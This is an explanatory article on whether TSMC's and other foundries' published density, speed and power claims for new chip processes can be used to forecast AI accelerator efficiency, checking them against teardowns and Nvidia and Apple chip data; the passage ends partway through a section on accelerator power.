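# Can foundries' own claims about each new chip process be used to forecast AI hardware efficiency?

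## What foundries announce about a new process, and how a forecast is built on it

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Three firms compete at the leading edge: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC is the only one that works purely as a foundry, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC*, and Nikkei estimates that it makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Foundries improve their manufacturing technology in generations, called processes or nodes, and sell each under a name such as N5, N2 or 18A.

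An accelerator is a chip used mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to the foundry's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

With each new process, a foundry publishes a few figures that compare it with one of its own earlier processes. These figures come out well before the process reaches volume production. TSMC (2022) gave the first ones for N2 in June 2022, but N2 entered high-volume manufacturing only in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later it still accounted for just 3% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company has already announced processes through 2029, so a forecast of how many operations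 per joule, or per dollar, AI hardware will deliver at the end of the decade can start from public numbers. It is much less clear how useful those numbers are for such a forecast.

### Process names

Until the 1990s, a process was named after a length that could be measured on the chip, usually the length of the transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) or half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation cut that length to about 0.7 of the previous one, which halves the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The names kept to this ratio, going from 130 nanometres to 90, 65 and 45, although gate lengths had already stopped matching them by then. In the early 2010s manufacturers turned to three-dimensional transistors, which let them improve a circuit without shrinking every part of it, but they kept lowering the number in the name.

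Real dimensions are now far larger than process names suggest. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes an experimental stacked transistor from Samsung, a type foundries expect to adopt some time after the current generation. Its gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is 42 nanometres, the smallest yet for this type.

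If process names were still lengths, moving from 3 to 2 nanometres would fit (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area. TSMC claims a little over 1.15 times as many in the 2024 paper abstract on its *Logic* page. The newest names use angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, but they aren't accurate measurements either. TSMC (2026) presents A13 as a direct shrink of A14, with dimensions 3% smaller rather than the 7% the names imply.

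### Power, voltage and leakage

One approximate formula covers most of what a process can do for energy efficiency:

power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency + leakage

The first term accounts for switching. When a transistor switches, it charges or drains the capacitance of the wires and gates connected to it, which takes energy that grows with the square of the supply voltage. Activity is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle. Leakage is the power lost to current that flows through transistors even when they are nominally off.

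Dividing the first term by frequency gives the energy per clock cycle, activity × capacitance × voltage², which does not depend directly on clock speed. A chip performs more operations per joule if its capacitance or voltage falls. Slowing the clock helps mainly because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage.

For about three decades, shrinking transistors improved density, speed and power per transistor together. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor. If that factor is again 0.7, capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor scales with capacitance, the square of voltage, and clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half. A chip of the same area can therefore hold twice as many transistors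 and run 40% faster on about the same power.

Leakage ended this in the mid-2000s. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and a circuit that has to stay fast on a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold too. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In experimental transistors that IBM presented at the VLSI Symposium, the current below the threshold changes tenfold for every 70 millivolts. The physical minimum for conventional transistors at room temperature is about 60 millivolts. At 70 millivolts per tenfold change, lowering the threshold by 210 millivolts increases leakage a thousandfold.

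So supply voltages nearly stopped falling. They were a little above 1 volt in the mid-2000s, and Intel measured the speed gain of its 18A-P process with a 0.75-volt supply. With voltage fixed, Dennard's calculation gives 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1, so power per transistor stays about the same, and a chip with twice as many transistors at the faster clock draws about twice the power.

Foundries now look for gains in the transistor's structure and wiring as well as its size. N2 is TSMC's first process in which the gate surrounds the transistor's channel on all sides, which reduces leakage (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*). A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, and TSMC expects this to cut the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. The designer still has to choose whether to use such a gain for a faster clock or for lower power.

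### The three claims

That choice explains the form of the announcements. A foundry normally makes three claims about a new process:

- **Density gain:** the factor by which more transistors, or more copies of the same circuit, fit in a given area.
- **Speed gain at equal power:** how much faster the same circuit can run while drawing the same power.
- **Power reduction at equal speed:** how much less power the same circuit draws at an unchanged clock.

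The speed and power figures are alternatives. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, added "not both, obviously" when it reported N5's 15% speed gain and 30% power reduction.

A density figure can refer to logic density, which covers only the circuits that compute, or to "chip density," which assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory (SRAM) and 20% analog circuits, as Shilov (2022) explains in *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. TSMC has measured speed on processor cores designed by Arm. It used a Cortex-A72 to measure N5's gain, according to the company statement in Notebookcheck's *TSMC initiates risk production for its 5 nm node, reveals performance details*, and an Arm core to benchmark A16. These general-purpose cores differ greatly from the large arrays of multipliers in an AI accelerator.

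Foundries also revise their claims, so the date of a figure matters. AnandTech's *TSMC's 5nm EUV Making Progress* gave an early power reduction of 20% for N5, but the 2019 paper on TSMC's *Logic* page gives 30%. For N3E, Shilov listed an 18% speed gain and a 34% power reduction in 2022, but TSMC now gives about 20% and over 30%. The density claim for A14 has fallen slightly. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, claimed a gain of "at least 1.2x" for mixed designs in April 2025, in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). In July 2026 the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said "close to 20%".

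| Process | Baseline | Density gain | Speed gain at equal power | Power reduction at equal speed | Source and date of claim | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.84× logic | 15% | 30% | TSMC, 2019 | First half of 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | About 1.3× chip | 18% | 34% | Shilov, June 2022 | Q4 2023 |
| N2 | N3 or N3E | Over 1.15× chip | 10–15% | 25–30% | TSMC, June 2022; density TSMC, 2024 | Q4 2025 |
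| A16 | N2P | 1.08–1.10× chip | 8–10% | 15–20% | VLSI Symposium, April 2026 | 2027 (ready in 2026) |
| A14 | N2 | Close to 1.2× chip | 10–15% | 25–30% | TSMC, July 2026 | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | About 1.06× (6% less area) | No figure | No figure | TSMC, April 2026 | 2029 |

The baseline column needs the most care. TSMC's 2022 release compared N2 with "N3", while Shilov's table from the same day uses N3E, a revised N3 that entered volume production in late 2023. By Shilov's figures, N3 was 10–15% faster than N5 and N3E was 18% faster, so a forecaster who picks the wrong baseline will be off by 3 to 7% on speed.

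A16's baseline is N2P, a version of N2 that is 5% faster, so the rows do not form a single chain. They cover two product lines, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). One line, which includes N2P, A14 and A13, is for phones and other client devices and gets a new process every year. The other, made up of A16 and its successor A12, has backside power, is for AI and other high-performance computing, and gets a new process every two years. Wei also reports interest in A14 from AI customers, so the split is not strict. TSMC has published no figures for A12, which is due in 2029 and is the process that a forecaster of accelerators would most like to know about.

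TSMC advertises A14 on its website with "up to" a 15% speed gain and "up to" a 30% power reduction, while Wei gives investors ranges of 10–15% and 25–30%. A forecaster who copies the website's figures uses the top of both ranges, probably without noticing.

Production dates are similarly loose. The VLSI Symposium's summary puts A16 in mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026, but TSMC's roadmap from the same month lists it under 2027. Zhang explained to Tom's Hardware that the process will be ready in 2026 and that customers will bring their products to volume in 2027. For a forecast of hardware that people can buy, 2027 is the earliest date, since finished chips still have to be packaged and built into servers. A14's schedule has held so far. In October 2026 Wei again gave 2027 for trial ("risk") production and 2028 for volume production (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

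Of the gains in the table, those in density have slowed the most. TSMC says N7 has three times the logic density of N16, its 16-nanometre process, with up to 30% more speed or 55% less power, though that step skipped a 10-nanometre generation. N5 offered 1.84 times the logic density of N7, and A14 offers 1.23 times that of N2. Power reductions have shrunk less, from 30% for N5 and 34% for N3E to 25–30% for both N2 and A14.

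### The forecasting argument

A forecaster can turn these claims into a forecast mostly by multiplying them. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, is made on N7. Its peak rate in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, is 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion operations per joule. Suppose Nvidia moved the same design through N5, N3E and N2 to A14 at the same clock speed. By TSMC's power claims, the chip would then draw 0.70 × 0.66 × (0.70 to 0.75) × (0.70 to 0.75) of its original power, which is 23 to 26%. Energy efficiency would rise 3.8 to 4.4 times, to between 3.0 and 3.4 trillion operations per joule in 2028. The speed claims for the same four steps give a gain of only 1.6 to 1.8 times, so the forecast depends on which claims the forecaster uses.

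Density similarly affects cost. If more copies of a design fit on a wafer and the wafer's price stays the same, each copy costs less and operations per dollar increase.

The calculation is easy because it assumes so much. It rests on six premises, and since each can fail while the others hold, each needs its own test, in this order:

1. **The claim holds for real chips.** A large accelerator has to gain about as much from the new process as the foundry's test circuit did. eeNews Europe cautioned that N2's published targets guarantee no customer those gains in a finished product.

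2. **Claims can be multiplied over generations.** This requires each claim to start from the process where the last one ended, under comparable test conditions. The confusion over N3 and N3E is a small example of how that can go wrong.

3. **Different firms fit on one scale.** Intel claims 9% more speed at equal power for 18A-P, but relative to its own 18A. To compare that with N2, someone first has to find an anchor, a measured chip or process at which the two firms' figures can be set equal. Semiconductor Engineering is doubtful about the whole exercise and concludes that "simple metrics for comparison no longer apply".

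4. **Process gains explain accelerator gains.** Designers also improve accelerators by changing the architecture, the packaging and the number format. If most of the past improvement came from those, a perfect forecast of the process would still miss most of what happens to the product.

5. **The gain reaches the workload.** An accelerator that is waiting for data from memory or from other chips gets little benefit from faster arithmetic.

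6. **The gain reaches the price.** Wafers do not stay at one price. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that a given amount of N2 capacity takes substantially more capital spending than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will take more still.

Forecasters differ on whether to use foundries' figures. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), relied partly on TSMC's process figures for their 2020 model of what AI chips cost to make and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers to fit its trends to the specifications and prices of chips already released. These product data don't depend on a foundry's choice of test circuit, but they become available years later than a roadmap.

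## Density claims and the density of finished chips

Density is the easiest of the three foundry claims to check, because an analyst can buy a phone, slice through its processor and measure the transistors under an electron microscope. In the best-documented case, TSMC claimed that N5 fits about 1.8 times as much logic into an area as N7, while measurements on Apple's chips showed a gain of about 1.5 times. Much of the gap arises because TSMC and the analysts chose to measure different things.

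### Standard cells and Bohr's formula

Designers usually build logic from standard cells rather than placing transistors one at a time. Each cell is a ready-made circuit that does one small job, such as combining two bits or storing one. Software places the cells side by side in rows, so all the cells in a row have the same height.

A cell's area depends on the gate pitch and the cell height. Its width, measured along the row, is a whole number of gate pitches. Its height, measured across the row, is the number of wiring tracks that cross the cell times the spacing of those wires, as Jones explains in *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018). On N5, six tracks at a spacing of 35 nanometres make a cell 210 nanometres tall.

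Gate pitch times cell height is still an incomplete measure, because a new process can also change how many gate pitches a cell needs. Mark Bohr, then a senior fellow at Intel, proposed a fuller one in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*. He rejected the simplest option of dividing a chip's transistor count by its area, because cache sizes and performance targets affect the result too much. His formula instead uses two very common cells. One is a two-input NAND gate, which has four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit and helps engineers test the chip.

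logic density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the balance of very small and very large cells in typical designs. Bohr wanted foundries to report memory separately because the amount of it varies so much between chips.

Angstronomics, a website that analyses chip processes, applied the formula to N7 and N5. It took the N5 dimensions from microscope images of Apple's A15 and assumed a flip-flop with 32 transistors. On N5, the NAND cell is 3 gate pitches wide and the flip-flop is 19. On N7, each cell is one gate pitch wider because neighbouring cells are separated by two dummy gates (gates that switch nothing) instead of one.

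| | N7 | N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Cell height | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| NAND area | 4 × 57 × 240 = 54,720 nm² | 3 × 51 × 210 = 32,130 nm² |
| NAND density (million transistors per mm²) | 73.1 | 124.5 |
| Flip-flop area | 20 × 57 × 240 = 273,600 nm² | 19 × 51 × 210 = 203,490 nm² |
| Flip-flop density (million transistors per mm²) | 117.0 | 157.3 |
| Weighted density (million transistors per mm²) | 90.6 | 137.6 |

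Density rises by a factor of 1.52 (137.6 ÷ 90.6). The smaller pitches account for a factor of only 1.28, and the missing dummy gate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.19.

N6, a later revision of N7, provides a check on this split because it keeps N7's pitches but uses the narrower separation between cells. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a MediaTek phone chip made on N6 and put its density at 107.7 million transistors per mm², 1.19 times N7's. Intel reported a similar benefit of about 20% from the same change on its 10-nanometre process, according to SemiWiki. So a designer who had already moved from N7 to N6 could expect N5 to give only 1.28 times N6's logic density.

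### TSMC's method

According to Angstronomics, TSMC bases its density claims for N5 on the area of an Arm Cortex-A72 core, not on pitches. Design software lays out the core on the old process and on the new one, and TSMC compares the two areas. TSMC also used this core for N5's speed claim.

A core's area on a given process depends on its target clock frequency. To make the core run faster, the design software swaps in larger cells that deliver more current, so the core grows. The density gain TSMC reports between two processes therefore depends on which clock frequency it chooses for the core on each.

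Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the core has these areas:

| Clock frequency | Area on old process | Area on new process | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz | 1.00 mm² | 0.65 mm² | 1.54× |
| 2.5 GHz | 1.25 mm² | 0.69 mm² | 1.81× |

The gain is larger at 2.5 GHz because the old process is close to its limit at that speed and needs many large cells, while the new one reaches it easily. Comparing the fast core on the old process with the slow core on the new one would give 1.25 ÷ 0.65 = 1.92. All three ratios correctly describe the same two processes. TSMC's own figures for N5's logic density gain have ranged from 1.7 to 1.84.

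A density gain that TSMC measures near the old process's top speed already includes some of the new process's speed gain. A forecaster who multiplies that density gain by the full speed gain therefore counts part of the improvement twice.

Still, the method has an advantage over Bohr's formula, which uses only two cells, a NAND gate and a flip-flop. A processor core also includes the wiring between cells, which limits how dense a design can be and is hard to judge from two isolated cells. A core contains many other kinds of cell too, some of which may shrink more than those two. Angstronomics accepts that the comparison is closer to real use, though it criticises TSMC's result.

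### The N5 discrepancy

TSMC's 2019 conference paper on N5 contained no transistor dimensions, so analysts estimated N5's density by multiplying the known density of N7 by the claimed gain, which gave about 171 million transistors per mm². Angstronomics calculated that this figure would require a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres and a cell height of about 180 nanometres. The A15's dimensions are larger, with a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres.

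Doubts had started earlier, with Apple's A14, the first chip on N5. It has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 million per mm². The A13, on N7, has 90 million per mm² by the figures in Tom's Hardware, which makes the A14 1.49 times as dense. But the same article gives the A13 an area of 98.48 mm². With Apple's count of 8.5 billion transistors, the A13 would have 86 million per mm², and the A14 would be 1.55 times as dense.

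SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) attributed the shortfall to on-chip memory, which shrank by a factor of only 1.35. If so, TSMC's logic claim could be right, and the rest of the chip lowered the average density. Angstronomics argued instead that logic density itself had increased by a factor of only 1.52.

A rough calculation can compare them. SemiAnalysis cites TSMC executive Geoffrey Yeap as saying that a typical phone chip is 60% logic, 30% memory, and 10% analog and input/output circuits. The calculation assumes that memory density rises by a factor of 1.35 and that the analog and input/output circuits do not shrink. If logic density rises by a factor of 1.84, the chip shrinks to 0.60/1.84 + 0.30/1.35 + 0.10 = 0.65 of its old area, a density gain of 1.54. If logic density rises by only 1.52, the chip shrinks to 0.72 of its old area, a gain of 1.39.

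Apple's 1.49 to 1.55 is closer to the first result. This is better for TSMC than Angstronomics allows, but it is far from proof because the A14 is a new design, not a shrunken A13. Angstronomics relies instead on the fact that the average density of phone chips has tended to match Bohr's figure for their process, as it does here (134 against 137.6 on N5, 90 against 90.6 on N7). But the site says this match "just so happened", and a chip's average includes memory and analog circuits that Bohr's formula leaves out.

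In the forum thread under Chen's *2nd A15 teardown (TSMC N5) from Angstronomics*, one poster called the sample behind the microscope measurement questionable, and another disliked the author's anonymity. SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, whose staff wrote the 2026 report on N6, has since also put N5 at around 138 million, which supports the measurement.

For a forecast, the density of the whole chip matters more than who is right about the logic. A customer who moved a whole phone chip from N7 to N5 got about 1.5 times the density, so using the claimed 1.8 would have made a forecast about 20% too high. If the forecaster multiplies claims across generations, that error carries into every later one.

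TSMC did better with N3E. Angstronomics found that the area of the Cortex-A72 now shrank roughly in line with the logic cells, and it put N3E's logic density at 215 million transistors per square millimetre, or 1.56 times N5's. A reader's comment at AnandTech offers weak support from a finished chip, relaying estimates of 217 to 227 million for logic areas in Apple's 3-nanometre A17.

Even this 1.56 depends on which N3E cells are counted. In the transistors used from N7 to N3E, current flows through upright fins of silicon. More fins carry more current but make the cell taller, so foundries offer several sets of cells, called libraries, for each process. The 215 million is for N3E's densest library, which alternates rows of two-fin and one-fin cells. With two-fin cells in every row, as in the N5 cells above, N3E reaches 182 million, according to a post in the thread under Nenni's *2nm Leaked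 Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*. That is 1.32 times the N5 figure.

### Memory and input/output circuits

SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Posters in Chen's thread calculate that SRAM cells, which each store one bit, became 1.29 times as dense from N7 to N5 but no denser from N5 to N3E.

N2 shrank the memory cell from 0.021 to about 0.0175 square micrometres, according to SemiWiki, which raises cell density by a factor of 1.2. But a memory block also needs circuits to read and write the cells, and these shrank less. The density of complete blocks rose from 33.55 to 38 megabits per mm², by the figures in PC Gamer's *New details of TSMC's next-gen N2 chip tech aren't totally stellar*, a factor of only 1.13. Over the two generations from N5 to N2, logic density rose by a factor of about 1.7 by Bohr's formula.

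Caches on real chips are much less dense than their memory cells alone. STEEL Team and colleagues found that memory arrays in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor reached 59 to 66% of the density the cells alone would allow.

Fins explain much of the difference between logic and memory. Foundries have made logic cells shorter by removing fins, and have made each remaining fin carry more current to compensate. Fukuzaki, in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, points out that SRAM cells do not have this option because the densest type already has only one fin per transistor.

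Input/output circuits shrink even less, because they need large transistors to drive signals through the package to other chips at voltages set by outside standards. Analog circuits also need large transistors, because small ones vary too much from one to the next.

TSMC's "chip density" figures are meant to account for all this by assuming a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. A poster in the thread under Chen's post reports the formula from a TSMC symposium as a weighted average of the three density gains. For N3E, that gives 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.28, which fits TSMC's claim of about 1.3.

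This average is correct only if the 50/30/20 split describes the chip after the move. If it describes the chip before the move, the new area is 0.5/1.56 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.82 of the old one, because only the logic shrinks, and the density gain is 1.22. A forecaster estimating the gain from moving an existing design to a new process should use the second calculation, preferably with the design's actual split.

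For N2, the order of calculation hardly matters because logic and memory improve by similar amounts. Tom's Hardware reports that logic alone becomes up to 1.2 times as dense. With memory at 1.13 times and analog unchanged, the two methods give overall density gains of 1.14 and 1.13 times, close to the 1.15 TSMC claims.

### Estimates for N2, 18A and SF2

Density estimates differ more for the newest processes. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, puts N2's logic density at 313 million transistors per mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. Applying Bohr's formula to the dimensions circulating among analysts gives about 236 million.

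| Process | TechInsights' estimate (million per mm²) | Gate pitch and cell height | Bohr's formula (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | About 272, if N2 is 1.15 times as dense | 48 nm, 143 nm | 215 |
| N2 | 313 | 48 nm, 130 nm | 236 |
| 18A | 238 | 50 nm, 160 nm | 184 |
| SF2 | 231 | No figures | No figure |

Most of the disagreement over N2's density comes from differing estimates for N3E. Dividing TechInsights' N2 figure of 313 by TSMC's claimed gain of 1.15 gives 272 for N3E, which is 27% more than Angstronomics' 215. The 1.15 gain is for a mixed chip, so the logic gain of 1.2 is arguably the better divisor. That gives 261, which is still 21% above Angstronomics' figure.

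It is less clear why TechInsights starts from a higher base. According to a post quoted in the thread under Nenni's comparison, estimates by Scotten Jones, the analyst whose explanation of cell height appears above, are about 30% higher than similar calculations for both N2 and 18A. The post's writer suggests that Jones used the densest library each process could theoretically offer, such as single-fin cells throughout for N3, which the writer had not seen in any product. The writer adds that cells on the newest transistors may also be narrower than those usually assumed in the formula. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* traces TechInsights' figures to conference papers and warns that the figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells.

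Intel's 18A process is the best test because Intel has published its dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a height of 160 nanometres for the dense cells. If the cells are as many gate pitches wide as N5's, the density is 184 million transistors per square millimetre. To reach 238 million, the cells would have to take up almost a quarter less area.

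Some of the other published numbers that seem to support the lower estimates are not independent evidence for them. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) reported figures of 236.17 for N2 and 184.21 for 18A from unnamed sources. Bohr's formula gives the same values to the second decimal for the dimensions in the table, so whoever supplied the figures probably calculated them the same way.

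STEEL Team and colleagues provide a stronger hint. They calculate a combined density of 460.2 million for AMD's MI450X, an accelerator that stacks an N2 chip on one made on N3P, a revision of N3E. If N2's density is 236 million, N3P's is 224 million, slightly higher than N3E's, as one would expect. If N2's were 313 million, N3P's would be only 147 million, far lower than N3E's. So at least one laboratory that takes chips apart appears to use the lower figure for N2.

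The lower figure for N2, 236 million, is also only 1.10 times N3E's 215 million, while TSMC claims up to 1.2 times for logic. The gain is even smaller, about 1.08 times, in the taller, faster cells that high-performance chips use. For these, the forum's dimensions give about 197 million for N2 and 182 million for N3E's two-fin cells. TSMC's claim may also be relative to the original N3, which Semiconductor Digest gives as the baseline for N2's chip density.

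The two sets of estimates disagree much more about absolute densities than about the ratios between them. N2 is 1.32 times as dense as 18A by TechInsights' figures and 1.28 times as dense by Bohr's formula. Comparisons between firms are therefore similar with either source, but they can mislead if one firm's density comes from one source and its rival's from the other.

All three processes are now in products, but public evidence from the finished chips is thin. The most informative case is Panther Lake, Intel's laptop processor on 18A. The process allows 32-nanometre spacing in the lowest layer of wires, but STEEL Team and colleagues report that Panther Lake uses 36 because Intel relied heavily on the larger high-performance cells. Those cells reach about 164 million transistors per mm² by Bohr's formula, rather than 184, so the first product gave up some of the density the process could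 have delivered. Intel credits backside power with about 10% more density, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.

The first chip made on Samsung's SF2 process is the Exynos 2600, a phone processor. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) describes SF2 as closer to an evolution of the earlier SF3 than to a step change. The report's public summary gives no density figure.

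Apple released the A20 Pro, made on N2, in September 2026. *Apple A20 Pro* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the chip is the same size as the A19 Pro but contains more hardware. That is consistent with a modest density gain, but nobody can yet repeat the A14 calculation. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) still listed no transistor count in late November.

### Nvidia's accelerators

Phone processors are the usual test of a new process because they are the first chips made on it. Accelerators are a different kind of chip, often close to 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia's published transistor counts and die areas allow the same calculation for its data-center GPUs. Nvidia describes B200 and Rubin as pairs of dies at the size limit, so their densities in the table are based on an assumed two dies of 858 mm² and would be higher if the dies were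 smaller.

| Accelerator | Process | Transistors (billion) | Area (mm²) | Average density (million per mm²) | Gain on previous chip | TSMC's density claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm, derived from N16 | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | – | – |
| A100 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 2.5× | 3× logic |
| H100 | 4N, in the N5 family | 80 | 814 | 98 | 1.5× | 1.84× logic |
| B200 | 4NP, in the N5 family | 208 | 2 × 858 (assumed) | 121 | 1.2× | No new generation |
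| Rubin | 3 nm | 336 | 2 × 858 (assumed) | 196 | 1.6× | About 1.3× chip |

The step from A100 to H100 is the closest match to the N5 case. Its density gain was 1.50, almost the same as Apple's 1.49, even though the designs are very different. Both gains from moving to the N5 family are well below the claimed gain for logic.

Absolute density differs between chips made on the same family of processes. H100 has 98 million transistors per mm², while Apple's A14 has 134 million. Angstronomics notes that N5's high-performance cells, which have three fins, reach 92.3 million, about H100's average. It calls the match a coincidence, but the comparison still shows why a forecaster can't multiply a process's peak density by an accelerator's area to estimate its transistor count.

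B200 fits less well with the idea that density comes from the process, because it packs at least 1.2 times as many transistors into a given area as H100 without a new generation of manufacturing. Nvidia's AD102, a graphics chip for gaming and workstations, is clearer evidence because it uses the same 4N process as H100. Its 76.3 billion transistors on 608.5 mm² come to 125 million per mm², 28% more than H100. That difference is larger than the whole density gain that TSMC claims for N2.

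Memory accounts for some of this. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, so a block with 33.55 megabits per mm² contains about 200 million transistors per mm², far more than N5's logic. Adding cache therefore raises a chip's average density, even though cache has barely shrunk. Bohr warned about this distortion when he rejected the simple count.

Unlike H100, Rubin exceeded the claimed density gain. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as B200 on what Nvidia describes as the same number of full-size dies, while TSMC's claimed gain for a whole chip was about 1.3 times. The true gain is smaller if some of Rubin's transistors are on separate input/output dies. The gain could also reflect more cache or greater use of dense cells. Applying TSMC's figure to B200 would have given a forecast of about 270 billion transistors for Rubin, roughly a fifth too few.

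## Speed and power claims and how chips test them

An analyst can check a density claim with a microscope, but a chip's speed and power depend on the voltage and clock at which it runs. A foundry's announced speed gain and power reduction describe the same improvement at two different settings, and they imply different gains in efficiency. For TSMC's A14 against N2, the speed gain implies 1.16 times as many operations per joule, and the power reduction implies 1.37 times as many. AMD's Vega, the AI accelerator that allows the cleanest test, gained about as much as the speed claim suggested.

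### How a foundry measures speed and power

The foundry builds the same circuit on both processes and runs each copy at a series of supply voltages. At each voltage, engineers record the circuit's highest working clock speed and the power it draws at that speed. On a graph with clock speed on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis, the results form one curve for each process. Both curves get steeper as they rise, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. The new process's curve lies below and to the right of the old one's.

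The foundry then picks a starting point on the old curve. The horizontal distance from there to the new curve gives the speed gain at the same power, and the vertical distance down to it gives the power reduction at the same clock speed. The gap between the curves varies, so a different starting point would give different percentages.

The simplest test circuit is a ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. Each inverter flips its input, so the loop keeps oscillating, and the frequency of oscillation shows how fast a single gate switches. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, report that a better contact to the gate made N2's ring oscillator more than 6% faster. A whole processor would probably gain less. According to All About Industries, a growing part of the delay in a real chip comes from the wires between gates,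 and the supply voltage drops on its way to the transistors.

Even a single circuit has many possible curves. N2 offers transistors with six different threshold voltages, spread over 200 millivolts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). If leakage changes with threshold voltage at the rate IBM reported for its experimental transistors, the type with the lowest threshold leaks about 700 times as much as the type with the highest. Designers can also mix short and tall cells. The foundry has to make all these choices for its test circuit to publish one percentage, and a customer may choose differently.

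The speed gain also depends on voltage. Tom's Hardware reports that N2's transistors run about 20% faster than the older fin type at 0.5 to 0.6 volts, while TSMC claims 15% for the process in general. A chip that runs at a low voltage could therefore gain more than 15%.

The article also describes the 15% as a gain "at the same voltage," whereas TSMC usually claims gains at equal power. At equal voltage, the new circuit completes more cycles per second but uses less energy per cycle, so its total power can rise or fall. Ignoring leakage, the gain in operations per joule then depends only on the energy per cycle, which the 15% doesn't measure.

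### Two efficiency gains from one claim

TSMC's single figures for A14 against N2 are 16% more speed at equal power, or 27% less power at equal speed. If a design does the same number of operations in each clock cycle on both processes, the two claims give:

- **Equal power:** 1.16 ÷ 1 = 1.16 times as many operations per joule.
- **Equal speed:** 1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37 times as many operations per joule.

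The second gain is larger because the designer uses the whole improvement to lower the voltage. In the first case, the designer raises the voltage again to reach a faster clock and loses much of the saving.

Multiplying the two gains would give 1.59, but no chip could achieve that through the process alone. It would have to run 16% faster while drawing 27% less power, and no point on the new process's speed-power curve combines the two.

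Most designers end up somewhere between the two. A simple way to estimate the result is to assume that power on the new process grows as a fixed power *n* of clock speed. Between TSMC's two points, a clock 1.16 times as fast takes 1 ÷ 0.73 times the power, so

n = ln(1 ÷ 0.73) ÷ ln(1.16) ≈ 2.1

This gives the following estimates for a design that moves from N2 to A14:

| Clock speed relative to N2 | Power relative to N2 | Operations per joule relative to N2 |
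|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The last row extrapolates beyond TSMC's two points and is probably optimistic, since the real curve keeps getting steeper. Raising the clock by 10% eliminates more than a third of the efficiency gain.

A designer could also run the chip more slowly than before. At 0.9 times the old clock, the same formula gives 1.54 times the operations per joule. But part of that gain comes from slowing down, which would have saved energy on N2 as well, so a forecaster shouldn't credit all of it to the new process.

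### Where accelerators sit on the curve

Makers of data-center accelerators have mostly raised power rather than keeping it constant or reducing it. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700, though the two chips have almost the same area. Power per square millimetre therefore rose almost 80%, from 0.48 to 0.86 watts.

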